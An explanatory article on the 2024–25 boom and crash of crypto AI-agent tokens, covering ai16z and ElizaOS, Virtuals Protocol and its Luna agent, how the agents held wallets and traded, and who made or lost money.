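# Crypto AI agents and the token boom of 2024–25: ai16z, ElizaOS and Virtuals Protocol

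## What were agent tokens, and what did their builders promise?

Agent tokens are tradeable crypto tokens sold in connection with an AI agent. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as posting a message or sending a payment, and other software carries them out. The tokens became a large speculative market in the last months of 2024, and two projects did the most to create this market. One was ai16z, an investment fund started by the programmer Shaw Walters and to be run by an AI agent. The other was Virtuals Protocol, a platform where anyone could create an agent and sell tokens in it. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, a study of AI agents that invest in crypto, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) put the combined value of such tokens at more than $3 billion and dated the peak to January 2025. By mid-2025, the tokens had lost between 88 and 99 percent of their value.

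### The basic terms

Crypto runs on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. An account on a blockchain is a wallet, and its private key is the secret number that authorises payments from it. Whoever can use the key controls the money, and no bank checks who they are. This is much of crypto's appeal to people who build agents, because a program can use a key but cannot pass a bank's identity check. The crypto exchange Coinbase promoted AgentKit, its software for giving agents wallets, with the line "every AI Agent deserves a wallet", which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) quotes in its survey of such tools.

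A token is a unit on such a ledger that holders can trade. Its market capitalisation is its price times the number of tokens, and this can differ widely from both the money a project has raised and the assets in its treasury, the project's own wallet. In late October 2024, ai16z held about $1 million of assets while its token's market capitalisation reached $96.6 million, according to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024).

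Many tokens are memecoins, whose price depends on attention and jokes rather than income or assets. Others belong to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a pooled fund or project in which token holders are meant to have a say. An agent token could be either or both. It did not necessarily entitle its holder to anything the agent owned or earned, so buyers had to look at what the builders had promised and how much of it they had built.

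### Truth Terminal sets the pattern

The boom began with Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey ran on X. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. According to The Information, someone then minted a memecoin called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in the bot's honour, the bot promoted it unprompted, and within ten days its value had passed $500 million. Ayrey had not issued the token, but he controlled the bot's wallet, which had received a gift of 1.93 million GOAT. In a post reproduced by IQ.wiki, he wrote that he managed the wallet himself and would move it to a trust or similar body.

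### ai16z: an agent as fund manager

Walters launched ai16z on 24 October 2024 on Daos.fun, a new site for raising investment funds. The organiser of a fund there sells tokens, trades with the proceeds for a fixed term and, if the fund succeeds, lets holders redeem their tokens for its assets. Holders can also sell earlier at the market price. ai16z had a one-year term.

The name ai16z was a play on a16z, the short name of Marc Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Its manager was to be "Marc AIndreessen", an agent modelled on Andreessen's writings. Walters insisted that this was not a parody and that the goal was to beat Andreessen at what he did best. According to the project's notes on a public audio session the next day, ai16z's *X Space 10-25-24* (2024), he argued that an AI Andreessen could be authentic only if it also outperformed the real one financially. The notes give no target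 rate of return and no period for measuring it.

The launch statement, signed by AI Marc as "Founding AI", is closer to a manifesto than a prospectus. ai16z (2024) promised "a high degree of autonomy" from the early stages, guided by the token holders' collective wisdom. It ultimately aimed to run an agent inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor that can run code and keep a key hidden even from the machine's operator. Other agents would welcome new members and moderate discussions, and the fund would back promising projects with capital and AI expertise.

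Token holders were to be the fund's advisers. Holders with more than a set number of tokens could talk to AI Marc in a chat channel, pitch ideas and recommend investments. The agent would weigh their advice by how their earlier tips would have performed and how many tokens they held. The project called the first part a "marketplace of trust" and defended the second as protection against manipulation. That defence has some merit, since fake accounts with no tokens would carry no weight, but the same rule gives influence to whoever buys the most. In a recap of 1 November, ai16z (2024) counted about 6,800 new token holders and said that one investor had held 16 percent of the supply before donating most of that stake to pay for development and reward contributors.

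The developers said on 25 October that AI Marc would trade on its own "in the near future" and that human intervention would be "minimized". They wanted the agent to carry out transactions itself rather than have people do it. The DAO would eventually use a form of futarchy, a system in which participants bet on the results of proposed decisions and the betting prices determine which ones to adopt. Humans would then influence the agent without fully controlling it.

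Two days later Walters and a co-host, Jin, held a question-and-answer session that was a good deal more sober. The project's summary, ai16z's *X Space 10-27-24* (2024), sets out a plan in three phases:

1. test the technical infrastructure;
2. trade on paper, with a virtual order book and no real money;
3. trade live with real assets, starting with basic trades.

The summary gives no dates for these phases. The hosts said the agents were currently running on test servers and developers' local machines. The TEE was not yet in place. Once it was, the software would generate the private keys inside it. The stated goal was "fully autonomous agents without developer control".

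A developer cannot quietly sign a payment with a key that is created inside sealed hardware and never leaves it. But if the agent runs on an ordinary server or laptop, whoever administers the machine can usually reach any key stored there. In its first week, ai16z had a treasury, thousands of investors and an actively traded token, while the feature meant to put the money beyond its developers' reach was still only planned. The developers said so openly during the session, but a buyer who had read only the launch statement, with its early "high degree of autonomy", could easily have thought otherwise. The recap of 1 November was again modest, describing "incremental progress" towards autonomous trades. It also disclosed that the donated tokens sat in a multi-signature wallet, which needs several key holders to approve a payment.

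Walters had also built Degen Spartan AI, or DegenAI, a more aggressive trading persona with its own token, which made up most of ai16z's early treasury. The fund's 1 percent management fee and its "carry", the manager's share of profits, were to be used to buy more of it. At the question-and-answer session, the hosts described the two projects as intentionally interlinked. Buyers of the fund were therefore taking a large position in another of its creator's tokens before AI Marc had made any investment decisions.

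Over the following months the pitch widened from one fund to the software beneath it, an agent framework called Eliza, whose reusable code let other people build agents. In January, the paper *Eliza* (2025) presented it as an "operating system" for crypto agents that would be usable without much coding experience and help investors draw useful intelligence from blockchain data. In an interview with the crypto outlet Unchained, Walters described agents as tools for financial autonomy, in a world where financial freedom drives human progress. The pitch still resembled the team's narrower original goal, which the team later described to Yu and colleagues as "aggregating alpha", or turning social-media sentiment, blockchain data and private information into trading signals, chiefly for small memecoins.

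### Virtuals Protocol: an agent as a company

Before it turned to agents, Virtuals was PathDAO, a gaming guild, which is a pool of investors that buys assets in crypto games and earns from their use. Coinranking's *What is Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)?* dates the company to 2021 and names its founders as Jansen Teng and Wee Kee Tiew, both former management consultants. In TechFlow's *Exclusive Interview with Virtuals Protocol Co-founder* (2024), Tiew said that PathDAO raised $16 million in December 2021 at a valuation of $600 million, near the top of the market, and that its token's valuation then fell to $6 million. By his account, the founders tried a dating app, an AI music project, a lending platform for gamers and clothing with electronic chips, and none of them worked. In 2023 they proposed a move into AI. Ninety percent of the members agreed, and PathDAO used its treasury to buy out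 the rest.

The company's first AI platform, launched early in 2024, offered tokens to people who contributed to AI models. It also failed to find a market. In Cerebral Valley's *Virtuals is building the co-ownership layer for AI agents* (2024), Teng said that crypto buyers had shown little interest in the company's infrastructure, so the team "leaned more into" what they did want, "the speculation side". In October 2024 Virtuals opened a launchpad where developers could issue a token for an agent.

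Teng argued that an agent that earns money, as a game character or an online influencer might, is a productive asset, so people can treat it like a company and sell pieces of its future gains. Teng also argued that because the agent has a crypto wallet, it can pay humans or other agents for services it cannot perform itself. CypherHunter's *Virtuals Protocol* reproduces the company's own description of agents as "the revenue-generating assets of the future".

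According to the research firm Four Pillars, which drew on Virtuals' documentation, each new agent came with one billion tokens. These traded against VIRTUAL, the platform's own token, so anyone who wanted a share of an agent first needed VIRTUAL. The agent's revenue was supposed to go into a treasury on the blockchain, which would periodically buy agent tokens on the market and destroy them, leaving each remaining token with a larger share of the whole. Holders would also vote on the agent's development. Teng went further in Analyse Asia's *Virtuals Protocol and the intersection of Agentic AI & Web3*, a podcast from early 2025 whose host disclosed that he advised Virtuals and owned its tokens. Teng described each agent as a small DAO whose holders controlled its wallet and spending.

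Early in the boom, Four Pillars reported that revenue-generating activities and treasury functions were not yet active and that most users came to launch and trade tokens. In a December interview, Teng said that the platform had generated close to $35 million in revenue in about six weeks and that the agents themselves owned almost 80 percent of it. Agents earned money by charging for their services and by collecting a 1 percent fee on every trade in their tokens. Teng did not split the total between the two sources, but most of it probably came from the trading fee. That fee is real money, but it stops when people stop trading the token, and it is not evidence that an agent has customers. The agents also did not strictly own the money, since Teng explained on the podcast that developers could draw on an agent's wallet to cover their costs.

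The larger vision was a "society of agents", in which an agent whose goal was fame but which could not write songs would hire one that could. Teng thought this needed between 100 and 1,000 specialised agents, and in December he counted about 20. He compared Virtuals to a nation-state with VIRTUAL as its currency, and suggested that people might one day work for an agent. He was more careful about how far the technology had come. That month he placed current agents at level two on a scale that ran to five or six, meaning they could pursue a goal and change strategy but were far from able to improve themselves. Virtuals also had little to do with some of the agents on its platform. Tiew admitted that he had heard of AIXBT, which soon became one of the best known, only the week before his interview.

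### Luna, the showcase

Virtuals held up Luna, an animated K-pop-style singer it had built itself, as its proof. Luna began on TikTok in 2024, dancing and chatting on live streams for tips. Tiew said it earned about $200 a day before it had a token. That figure roughly fits Teng's range of $5,000 to $10,000 a month for the company's AI influencers, and is the best evidence that one of Virtuals' agents earned money from an audience outside crypto. Teng also said that Luna was not yet fully autonomous at the time.

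The bolder claims date from October 2024. According to Teng, Virtuals first issued the LUNA token, showed Luna acting on its own a week later, and gave it control of a wallet the week after that. Solana Compass dates the change to 21 October, when an upgrade named "Sentient Mode 2.0" supposedly let Luna run its X account without human oversight, and the first tips to users to 26 October. Luna later paid another agent, STIX, for generating images. AMBCrypto called this a historic first and put the payment at 0.261 VIRTUAL, or roughly a dollar. Teng says Luna also paid people to paint graffiti of it. *Building a Virtual Nation*, a 2026 essay that Decentralised.co wrote with Virtuals, later described the artists as working in cities around the world.

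Payments like these may well have happened, and a blockchain keeps a record of any that went through it. But for every public agent wallet that Yu and colleagues examined, the data showed what the wallet did, not whether a program or a person initiated it.

Luna's own statements, whether boasts or admissions, should not carry much weight, because a language model playing a character is a poor source on its own workings. Shift Happens' *I interviewed Luna* (2025), a podcast from January of that year, opened with the host's assurance that Luna could think and act without any human help. Luna cited a $500 mural commission and a net worth of $1.2 million. It also admitted to "some scripted elements", rated its autonomy eight out of ten, and said it could not yet start a task without a prompt from a human or a trigger event.

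Tiew said that a dedicated group at Virtuals, including technical and marketing staff, looked after Luna. When TikTok kept restricting the account's reach, the company paused Luna's work there and moved the team to X. So people chose where Luna performed, even if software determined what it did there.

### Two different promises

Both projects sold tokens tied to AI agents that were supposed to act for themselves, but the tokens were supposed to gain value in different ways. The ai16z treasury would grow if AI Marc picked good investments, and holders had a fairly definite claim on that treasury when the fund's term ended. A Virtuals agent had to attract people who would pay for its songs, market tips or company. Token holders would then get their return through buybacks, which the platform had not yet switched on when Four Pillars described them.

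Autonomy also mattered more to ai16z than to Virtuals. It was close to the whole product for ai16z, because a fund whose developers make the trades is an ordinary fund, and the promise of incorruptibility depended on no developer having access to the keys. Virtuals' Luna could still be a profitable entertainment business with staff behind it, much as a pop star with a manager can be, though it would not be the self-directing economic actor that was advertised.

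The comparison with shareholders was the weaker part of Virtuals' pitch. Decentralised.co likens agent tokens to shares in the Dutch East India Company, which let ordinary citizens invest in a business that owned ships and paid out profits. An agent token gave its holder only what its code and builders provided, which in the autumn of 2024 was mostly the ability to resell it.

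## How could an agent hold a wallet and trade?

A language model only produces text, so an agent needs other software to make a payment. That software reads the model's output, builds a transaction and signs it with a private key. Eliza and Virtuals both supplied such software, and in both cases people decided what the agent could do and where its key was stored.

### One message through Eliza

Eliza is an ordinary program in TypeScript, a language common among web developers. The operator first writes a character file, which sets out the agent's background, its manner of speaking, the language model it uses and the services it connects to. For AI Marc, the project's page elizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson* gathers Andreessen's biography, his essays and a list of 25 books he recommends. (The project took the name ElizaOS in January 2025.)

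Suppose a user on the chat service Discord asks a trading agent to swap 1 SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, for USDC, a token pegged to the dollar. The request goes through five steps:

1. A client, the part of Eliza that connects to Discord, passes the message to the core program, which retrieves earlier conversation from memory.
2. Providers add current information to the prompt, such as the time, the wallet's balance and token prices.
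3. The model chooses an action from a list. Each action has several names, so "swap tokens" and "trade tokens" both lead to the same code.
4. The code for that action takes over. In the example that *Eliza* prints, it first looks up a trust score and refuses the trade if the score is too low. Otherwise the plugin finds a price through Jupiter, a service that compares Solana exchanges, then signs the swap and sends it to the network.
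5. Evaluators go over the conversation, pick out facts worth keeping and update the agent's memory.

The model makes the decision in the third step, and conventional code does most of the rest.

Eliza handled trading through optional plugins. Yu and colleagues counted more than 90 plugins in its registry and noted that an agent without a trading plugin could not make blockchain transactions, though it could still post on X about supposed trades. To enable trading on Solana, the operator installed the Solana plugin and entered the wallet's secret key in its settings, according to elizaOS's documentation. The agent could then swap and send tokens, or create a memecoin and buy some of it in one action. As good practice, the documentation recommends that the operator set a maximum transaction size and a daily limit.

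Anyone can read Eliza's source code, but Yu and colleagues note that outsiders cannot audit which plugins a deployed agent uses.

### How the trust score worked

Token holders were to advise AI Marc, and they would presumably often own the tokens they recommended. The trust score was meant to identify which advisers were worth listening to. An adviser would name a token and say how strongly they believed in it. At first, the agent would only simulate buying the token at the market price. It would then follow the token and update the adviser's score when it closed the position.

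elizaOS's *Trust Engine* gives the formula:

score = 100 × (0.30 S + 0.20 P + 0.20 C + 0.15 (1 − R) + 0.15 A)

Here S is the share of the adviser's tips that succeeded, P is the average performance of the tokens, C is the adviser's consistency, R is the riskiness of the tips, and A is the adviser's recent activity. In the example below, each runs from 0 to 1.

An invented adviser with six successes in ten tips, P = 0.5, C = 0.7, R = 0.4 and A = 1 has a score of 66. The adviser then recommends another token with high conviction, and the simulated trade makes 30 percent. S rises from 6/10 to 7/11. If P also rises to 0.55 and nothing else changes, the new score is about 68. If the token had instead fallen and lowered P to 0.45, the score would have been about 63.

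Conviction affects the size of the purchase, although it does not appear in the formula. The Solana plugin calculates separate amounts for low, medium and high conviction.

The formula does not adjust for the number of tips, so an adviser with one lucky tip has a perfect success rate and collects the full 30 points. An adviser with a large following could also inflate their score by recommending a thinly traded token, which would push up its price. The developers list gaming and collusion as risks in their notes on AI Marc, and propose audits and anomaly detection in response.

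The safeguards against bad tokens look unfinished. The sample code defines four standards: at least $1,000 of liquidity (money available to trade against), at least 100 holders, no holder with more than 20 percent, and at least $500 of daily volume. Of these, the function as printed checks only liquidity, though the code also rejects tokens with a scam warning. The $1,000 minimum is very low for a fund with millions of dollars.

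The idea continued beyond the original plan for AI Marc. elizaOS's *Social Alpha Plugin* describes a later add-on that tracks both positive and negative tips and scores people on the accuracy of their past tips.

### AI Marc's selling rule

The notes on AI Marc also contain a rule for selling tokens from the treasury, and it is much simpler than the trust score. It depends mainly on how much of a token people have traded in the past 24 hours:

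- Below $500,000, AI Marc sells at most $500 of the token at a time and waits at least five hours between sales.
- Above $500,000, it sells whenever someone else buys, in an amount equal to 20 to 40 percent of that purchase.

If a buyer spends 10 SOL on a heavily traded token, AI Marc sells a randomly chosen amount worth between 2 and 4 SOL. For a thinly traded token, the limits allow at most five sales a day, or $2,500. A fund that sells a large position in a small token all at once will drive the price down sharply before it has finished, so it is better to sell slowly or while other people are buying.

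This is a sensible way to sell, but it doesn't need a language model's judgement. A short conventional program could read the volume, draw a random number and place the order, and traders used such programs long before anyone called them agents.

Little is known about the trades that followed. According to the same notes, the fund put 70 percent of its profits into its own token, ai16z, and had bought more than 200,000 "so far". The notes don't include a date, purchase price or list of transactions. Yu and colleagues found that the treasury's three largest holdings were DegenAI's token, a token called FXN and ai16z itself, which fits that policy. But putting a fixed share of profits into one token is again a fixed rule, so it isn't evidence that AI Marc could pick investments.

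elizaOS's *Autonomous Investing by AI Agents* advertised more than $25 million under management and said agents used the assets to "execute precise trade strategies". By contrast, Blockworks' *Stanford lab partners with team behind 'ai16z' AI agent project* described both AI Marc's trading and the marketplace of trust as still to come.

### What the Eliza paper said about its maturity

Walters and his co-authors were fairly candid in January 2025 about how far Eliza had developed. They described three stages for a crypto agent. In the first, it can create wallets, transfer tokens, use social media and make basic trades, and its developers have tested it for dangerous behaviour. The second adds newer AI tools, such as video generation and document retrieval, and better privacy and safety features. In the third, which they call the "ultimate goal", the agent can plan for itself and work out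 how to carry out an instruction without human help.

They placed Eliza between the first and second stages and expected autonomous planning "within the forthcoming years". ai16z's market capitalisation peaked that same month at about $2.7 billion, according to Yu and colleagues.

The paper's one standard benchmark, GAIA, supports the same conclusion. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reasoning and tool use. A group of three Eliza agents, which voted on each answer, got 19 percent right, compared with 49 percent for the best system in the comparison. On the hardest questions, they got 4 percent right. The paper doesn't test whether an Eliza agent could trade at a profit.

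### How Virtuals' agents decided and paid

Virtuals' counterpart to Eliza was GAME, short for Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities. The developer gives the agent a goal, a personality and a description of the world it operates in. According to the software's instructions on the code-security site Socket, a high-level planner breaks the goal into tasks and hands each to a "worker". The worker plans the detailed steps and calls functions to carry them out. Virtuals Protocol says a function can be any piece of code, so it might post a message, look up a price or send a payment.

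An agent whose goal is to increase its savings might have one worker that reads market news and another that trades. The planner directs the first to find promising tokens and the second to buy one. As with Eliza, the developer decides whether to include a trading function.

Virtuals represented each agent as a non-fungible token (NFT), a unique token on a blockchain, and attached a wallet to it. *ERC-6551* (Windle, Giang and colleagues, 2023) defines the technical standard for such wallets. By default, whoever holds the NFT can authorise payments from its wallet, though a developer can write rules that add other signers or exclude the holder.

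Who held the NFTs therefore matters. rya-sge (2024), in *Virtual Protocol, create co-ownership AI agents*, a blog post largely copied from Virtuals' documentation, describes a "protocol-owned vault" that sits above all the agents and owns everything beneath it. If the default rule applied, the platform's vault would have had final authority over an agent's wallet. At least some wallets must have had additional rules, since Teng said that developers could draw on them, but the agent did not own itself in either case.

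### The bonding curve

A new agent token had no buyers or sellers, so Virtuals used a bonding curve, a formula that sets the price from the amount already bought. Pear by Virtuals, a guide to the platform, gives an example in which a first purchase of 2,000 VIRTUAL, then worth about $3,000, bought 24.8 percent of an agent's tokens and gave the token a market capitalisation of 10,600 VIRTUAL.

These figures fit a constant-product curve, a common design in which the amount of VIRTUAL in the pool multiplied by the number of agent tokens left in it stays the same. The best fit starts with one billion agent tokens and a notional 6,000 VIRTUAL, and takes a 1 percent fee from the purchase. The last row below extends the formula to 42,000 VIRTUAL, without fees.

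| VIRTUAL paid in | Agent tokens left in the pool | Price of one token, in VIRTUAL | Market capitalisation, in VIRTUAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 million | 0.000006 | 6,000 |
| 2,000 | 752 million | 0.0000106 | 10,600 |
| 42,000 | 125 million | 0.000384 | 384,000 |

The price rises 64-fold from the first row to the last. By the last row, buyers have paid in about $63,000, while the token's market capitalisation is roughly $576,000. The first buyer's 248 million tokens are worth about 95,000 VIRTUAL on paper, more than twice what all buyers have paid in total. If the first buyer sold all of these tokens on the curve, they would receive about 32,000 VIRTUAL, still 16 times what they paid. The sale would remove about three-quarters of the money in the pool.

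At 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduated" to a pool on Uniswap, an exchange that runs on a blockchain. The protocol locked the pool for ten years, as the crypto news site Forkast explains. The lock prevented a creator from withdrawing the pool and disappearing, but large holders could still sell.

VaderAI's *Graduation*, a guide from one of the platform's best-known agents, says that an agent gained access to GAME, the platform's own decision-making system, only after reaching the graduation threshold. People could therefore trade an agent's token before the agent had GAME. A creator could also pay the whole 42,000 VIRTUAL in the first transaction, which other traders took as a sign of commitment.

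Virtuals changed these terms several times. In April 2025 it introduced Genesis, which replaced the curve with a system that allotted tokens based on users' participation, according to the crypto investor DWF Labs. Later launch options used the curve again for some projects. One called Titan, for established teams, did not use it and required a minimum valuation of $50 million, according to the exchange MEXC.

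By October 2026 the standard route again used a curve with the 42,000 VIRTUAL threshold and the ten-year lock, according to Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026). Coin Bureau is a review site that may earn commissions on its links. A second route, Occupy, prices agent tokens against tokenised company shares instead of VIRTUAL. An agent can now also use the platform without having a token.

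### What token holders owned

Coin Bureau points out that an agent token does not automatically give its holder company shares, ownership of the software or an enforceable claim on revenue. Holders' rights differ between projects.

Under Virtuals' 2024 documentation, holders could take part in governance by delegating their tokens to validators, who decided which changes to an agent's models and data to accept. But the tradeable token that most people bought was separate from the agent itself, which was an NFT, and from the NFTs with rights to rewards that went to people who contributed models or data.

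The documentation also promised that an agent's wallet would pass revenue "back to the owners". Under the October 2026 terms, 70 percent of the standard 1 percent trading fee normally goes to the agent's creator and 30 percent to Virtuals' treasury. Coin Bureau cites data from DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto finance, showing that token holders received no revenue in the preceding 30 days. Virtuals kept about $160,000 in that time.

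The ai16z token's firmer claim, on the fund's treasury, did not extend to the Eliza software, which anyone could copy for free.

### Paying another agent

Teng's "society of agents" needed a way for one program to hire another without trusting it. Virtuals' answer was the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), which opened as a public beta on 3 July 2025, according to the investment firm RockawayX, about six months after agent tokens peaked. It uses escrow, meaning that a contract on the blockchain holds the payment until the work is done:

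1. The client agent finds a provider and creates a job.
2. The provider proposes a price.
3. The client pays that amount into escrow.
4. The provider delivers the work.
5. The client or a separate evaluator checks it. Approval releases the money to the provider, and rejection returns it to the client.

Escrow works well against a provider that takes the money and delivers nothing, but it helps much less when the two sides disagree about quality. Forkast considers the evaluator the main difference between ACP and other payment systems. However, an evaluator may be a language model that misjudges the work, and one of the parties may control it.

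Virtuals says that more than 2,000 agents have joined ACP, a small share of the 17,000 that Yu and colleagues counted on the platform by September 2025. Virtuals' figures for October 2026 show 2.28 million completed jobs and $4.08 million in total revenue, or about $1.80 a job. One agent, Ethy AI, which automates transactions for its users, accounted for almost half the jobs. These figures are weak evidence of independent demand, because they do not separate outside customers from agents that pay one another, and because Virtuals has offered qualifying agents rewards of up to $1 million a month.

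### Who could move the money

In a basic Eliza setup, the developer could also use the agent's wallet by opening it in another program. Anyone who broke into the computer that held the key could do the same. The agent might make every trade by itself for months, but only because the developer chose not to interfere.

When a platform controls the account, investors must trust the company and its code instead. This can be better if the contract limits what each party can do, for example by capping payments or requiring two signatures. It can also give one company power over thousands of wallets. The NFT standard permits either arrangement, so a buyer would need to read the particular wallet's contract, and few memecoin buyers were likely to do so.

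A trusted execution environment offers the strongest protection of the three, since a key created inside it never has to leave. But the developer still writes the software, and someone who can install a new version, or edit the character file and the list of permitted actions, may be able to redirect the money without seeing the key. Outsiders would need proof of which code is running and who can change it. Yu and colleagues also call for records that link each trade to the decision behind it.

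Sealed hardware also cannot prevent the agent from making a bad payment with its own key. An automated security scan on skills.sh, a directory of add-ons for AI agents, flagged an Eliza add-on because it exposed a model to strangers' posts while giving the model direct access to money.

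## How did the boom and crash unfold, and who made or lost money?

ai16z raised $75,000 when it launched on Daos.fun in October 2024, according to The Block's *Eliza Labs migrating from 'experimental' ai16z token to elizaOS* (2025). Ten weeks later its token had a market capitalisation of about $2.7 billion, and in August 2026 the token that replaced it was worth about $2.1 million. Virtuals' token, VIRTUAL, peaked within a day or so of ai16z and has also lost more than 90 percent of its value.

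### ai16z's rise

Andreessen set off the token's first jump. Within three days of the launch, he posted a screenshot of AI Marc's profile on X with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN", and in another post he shared the fund's avatar and wrote "Hey, I have that T-shirt". Neither post recommended the token, but buyers rushed in, and Daos.fun reportedly crashed. The fund's market capitalisation briefly reached nearly $100 million, about 100 times its assets, before falling to about $50 million by the afternoon of 27 October, according to The Block. Over roughly the next two months, its market capitalisation rose more than fifty-fold.

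Sources disagree about when ai16z peaked and how high. CoinMarketCap's *ai16z price* (2025) gives a record price of $2.48 on 2 January 2025. ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* reports that a later investor lawsuit gives $2.47 on the same day and a market capitalisation of more than $2.6 billion. Yu and colleagues put the peak at $2.717 billion on 9 January, and The Block once placed it in December.

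The best-supported date for the record is 2 January. The price that day was $2.47, which values the roughly 1.1 billion ai16z tokens at $2,717 million and matches even the study's figure. The Block's *AI agent tokens reel from a steep market correction* (2025) reported that the price fell from $2.26 to $1.10 in the week to 13 January, which makes a record on the 9th unlikely.

### The fall, the rename and the new token

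By early February ai16z was trading at about $0.38, 85 percent below its peak. The lawsuit puts the fall at 92 percent by March.

Walters announced in late January that the project was changing its name from ai16z to ElizaOS. Chris Dixon, who runs Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, said the firm had asked for the change because the old name was "creating a little bit of confusion", according to Unchained's *ai16z is rebranding as elizaos after request from venture firm a16z*. Walters said the fund's assets had grown 300-fold in three months, ForkLog reported. That is consistent with growth from $75,000 to $23 million, which Yu and colleagues give as the treasury's peak. The token kept the name ai16z until the autumn, and by late September its price had fallen to $0.094, with a market capitalisation of $104 million.

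In November 2025 the project began to replace ai16z with a new token, also called ElizaOS. The planned supply rose tenfold, from 1.1 billion to 11 billion, so holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep the same share of the supply. They received six, and the project kept the other four.

A holder with 11 million ai16z, or 1 percent of the supply, ended up with 66 million ElizaOS tokens, or 0.6 percent of the planned total. The remaining 4.4 billion tokens were for the team, private investors, a foundation, community funds and trading liquidity. Only 882 million of these entered circulation at first, so the holder's share of circulating tokens initially fell to about 0.88 percent (ElizaOS, 2025). The team's tokens were locked for a year and then due for release over the next two.

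Bankless' *Eliza's Ethereum Migration* called the 40 percent a "tithe" and criticized the project's documentation for not explaining what the new token was for. Walters planned to buy tokens back with revenue from a cloud product that was not yet out.

By mid-2026, ElizaOS tokens traded at about $0.0007 each, with a market capitalisation of $5.5 million, according to CoinGecko's *Top AI Agents Coins by Market Cap*. Someone who had bought one ai16z token at the $2.47 peak and swapped it for six ElizaOS tokens was left with tokens worth less than half a cent in total. The market capitalisation more than halved again before August.

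### VIRTUAL and its fees

VIRTUAL reached its highest price, $5.07, on 1 January 2025, according to DefiLlama. BeInCrypto's *VIRTUAL Exceeds $5 Billion Market Cap but Faces 15% Pullback* reported that its market capitalisation briefly passed $5 billion the next day. By 13 January the price had fallen to $2.60.

Unlike ai16z, VIRTUAL made a substantial but temporary recovery. On 8 May it rose above $2 for the first time since January, having roughly quadrupled in a month, according to Jakobson's *AI Agent Token VIRTUAL Rallies to Multi-Month High*. Virtuals was updating its Genesis launches at the time. By 19 November 2026 VIRTUAL had fallen to $0.43, 91.6 percent below its peak, with a market capitalisation of $280 million. It has since fallen to about $0.26, with a market capitalisation of $171 million, according to CoinGecko, after a week in which the whole crypto market lost about a fifth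 of its value.

Prices are a better guide here than market capitalisations, which depend on which tokens are counted. The $5 billion figure included all one billion VIRTUAL tokens, but trackers now count only the 658 million in circulation, which puts the peak at about $3.3 billion.

The platform's fees fell even faster than its token's price. DefiLlama records fees of $14.8 million in December 2024 and $16.6 million in January 2025, then $2.0 million in February and $0.7 million in March. Lim's *Virtuals Protocol Revenue Craters by 95%* reports that daily revenue dropped from $1.1 million on 2 January to $35,000 on 27 February, and attributes the drop to weak demand for new agents. Monthly fees recovered to $5.2 million in May 2025 but were only about $232,000 in October 2026.

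Virtuals still made money from the boom because traders paid the fee whether they won or lost. The company's treasury has kept about $41.8 million in total, more than half of it from December 2024 and January 2025. DefiLlama records no revenue for token holders in any month.

### Explanations for the crash

The first fall was specific to agent tokens. Bitcoin stayed near $95,000 in the week that ai16z and VIRTUAL lost about half their value. Blockworks' *AI agent sector suffers 44% market cap wipeout* (2025) said the tokens depended on "promised — rather than current — utility" and that traders moved quickly between themes. The Block cited market volatility and the difficulty of telling memecoins from genuinely autonomous software. It also quoted Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly, who thought most agents were chatbots with memecoins attached and expected the novelty to wear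 off.

Profit-taking is another likely cause. BeInCrypto counted more than $28 million in realised profits on VIRTUAL around its peak, and the investors' lawsuit alleges that large ai16z holders began selling millions of dollars' worth of tokens on 3 January.

Two better-known events came too late to have started the fall. Donald Trump launched his own memecoin on the evening of 17 January, and by the next morning its market capitalisation had passed $6.75 billion, as Fortune (2025) reported. It may have drawn speculators away from agent tokens, but ai16z had already halved. In late January, technology stocks fell in response to a cheap and capable AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Protos' *AI agent market cap down almost 50% across January* linked this to a 19 percent fall in agent tokens within a day. A cheaper model should make agents cheaper to run, so investors may have been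 selling anything with AI in its name.

Timing alone does not prove that any of these events caused the crash. The price of a token that depends on attention can fall simply because enough holders decide to sell, and observers then blame the day's news. Part of the longer decline was also common to smaller crypto tokens. An index of 50 of them fell by nearly 70 percent in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Reels From a $200 Billion Crash as Casino Crowd Moves On* (2025), but ai16z had already lost more than that by early February.

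Nobody has a reliable figure for how much the sector lost. The Block put the sector's January peak at more than $15 billion, and Blockworks put it at $20 billion. Protos gave a figure of about $10 billion for the start of the year, although both Protos and Blockworks took their numbers from the tracker cookie.fun.

### How Yu and colleagues counted profits and losses

The most detailed evidence on who made and lost money is a May 2026 study by Yu and colleagues. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, the company behind the Avalanche blockchain. Both employers benefit when crypto does well, so hostility to the industry is unlikely to explain the unflattering results. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to "immature market structure", which is a gentle interpretation of their figures.

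The profit analysis covers 11 Solana projects with public treasury wallets. Seven of them, including ai16z, used the ElizaOS framework, and the other four include Truth Terminal. In total, 925,323 wallets held the projects' tokens at some point.

The researchers looked at each wallet's balance at the end of each day. They counted any increase as a purchase at that day's median price and any decrease as a sale. They matched each sale with the wallet's oldest remaining tokens and valued unsold tokens at the latest price.

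Suppose a wallet buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $2, then sells 150 at $1.50. It makes $50 on the first 100 and loses $25 on the next 50, for a realised profit of $25. It paid $100 for the 50 tokens it has left. If the price then drops to $0.10, they are worth $5, and the wallet is down $70 overall.

### Who won and who lost

By the end of February 2026, holders were down a combined $191.7 million. About 62 percent of wallets had lost money, 28 percent had made a profit and the rest had broken even. Each project's combined result below is its average result per wallet multiplied by its number of wallets.

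| Project | Wallets | Median result | Wallets that lost money | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$3.93 | 66.6% | −$4.5 million |
| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | −$0.01 | 53.8% | +$24 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | −$0.19 | 65.8% | +$8 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$29.69 | 78.1% | −$166 million |
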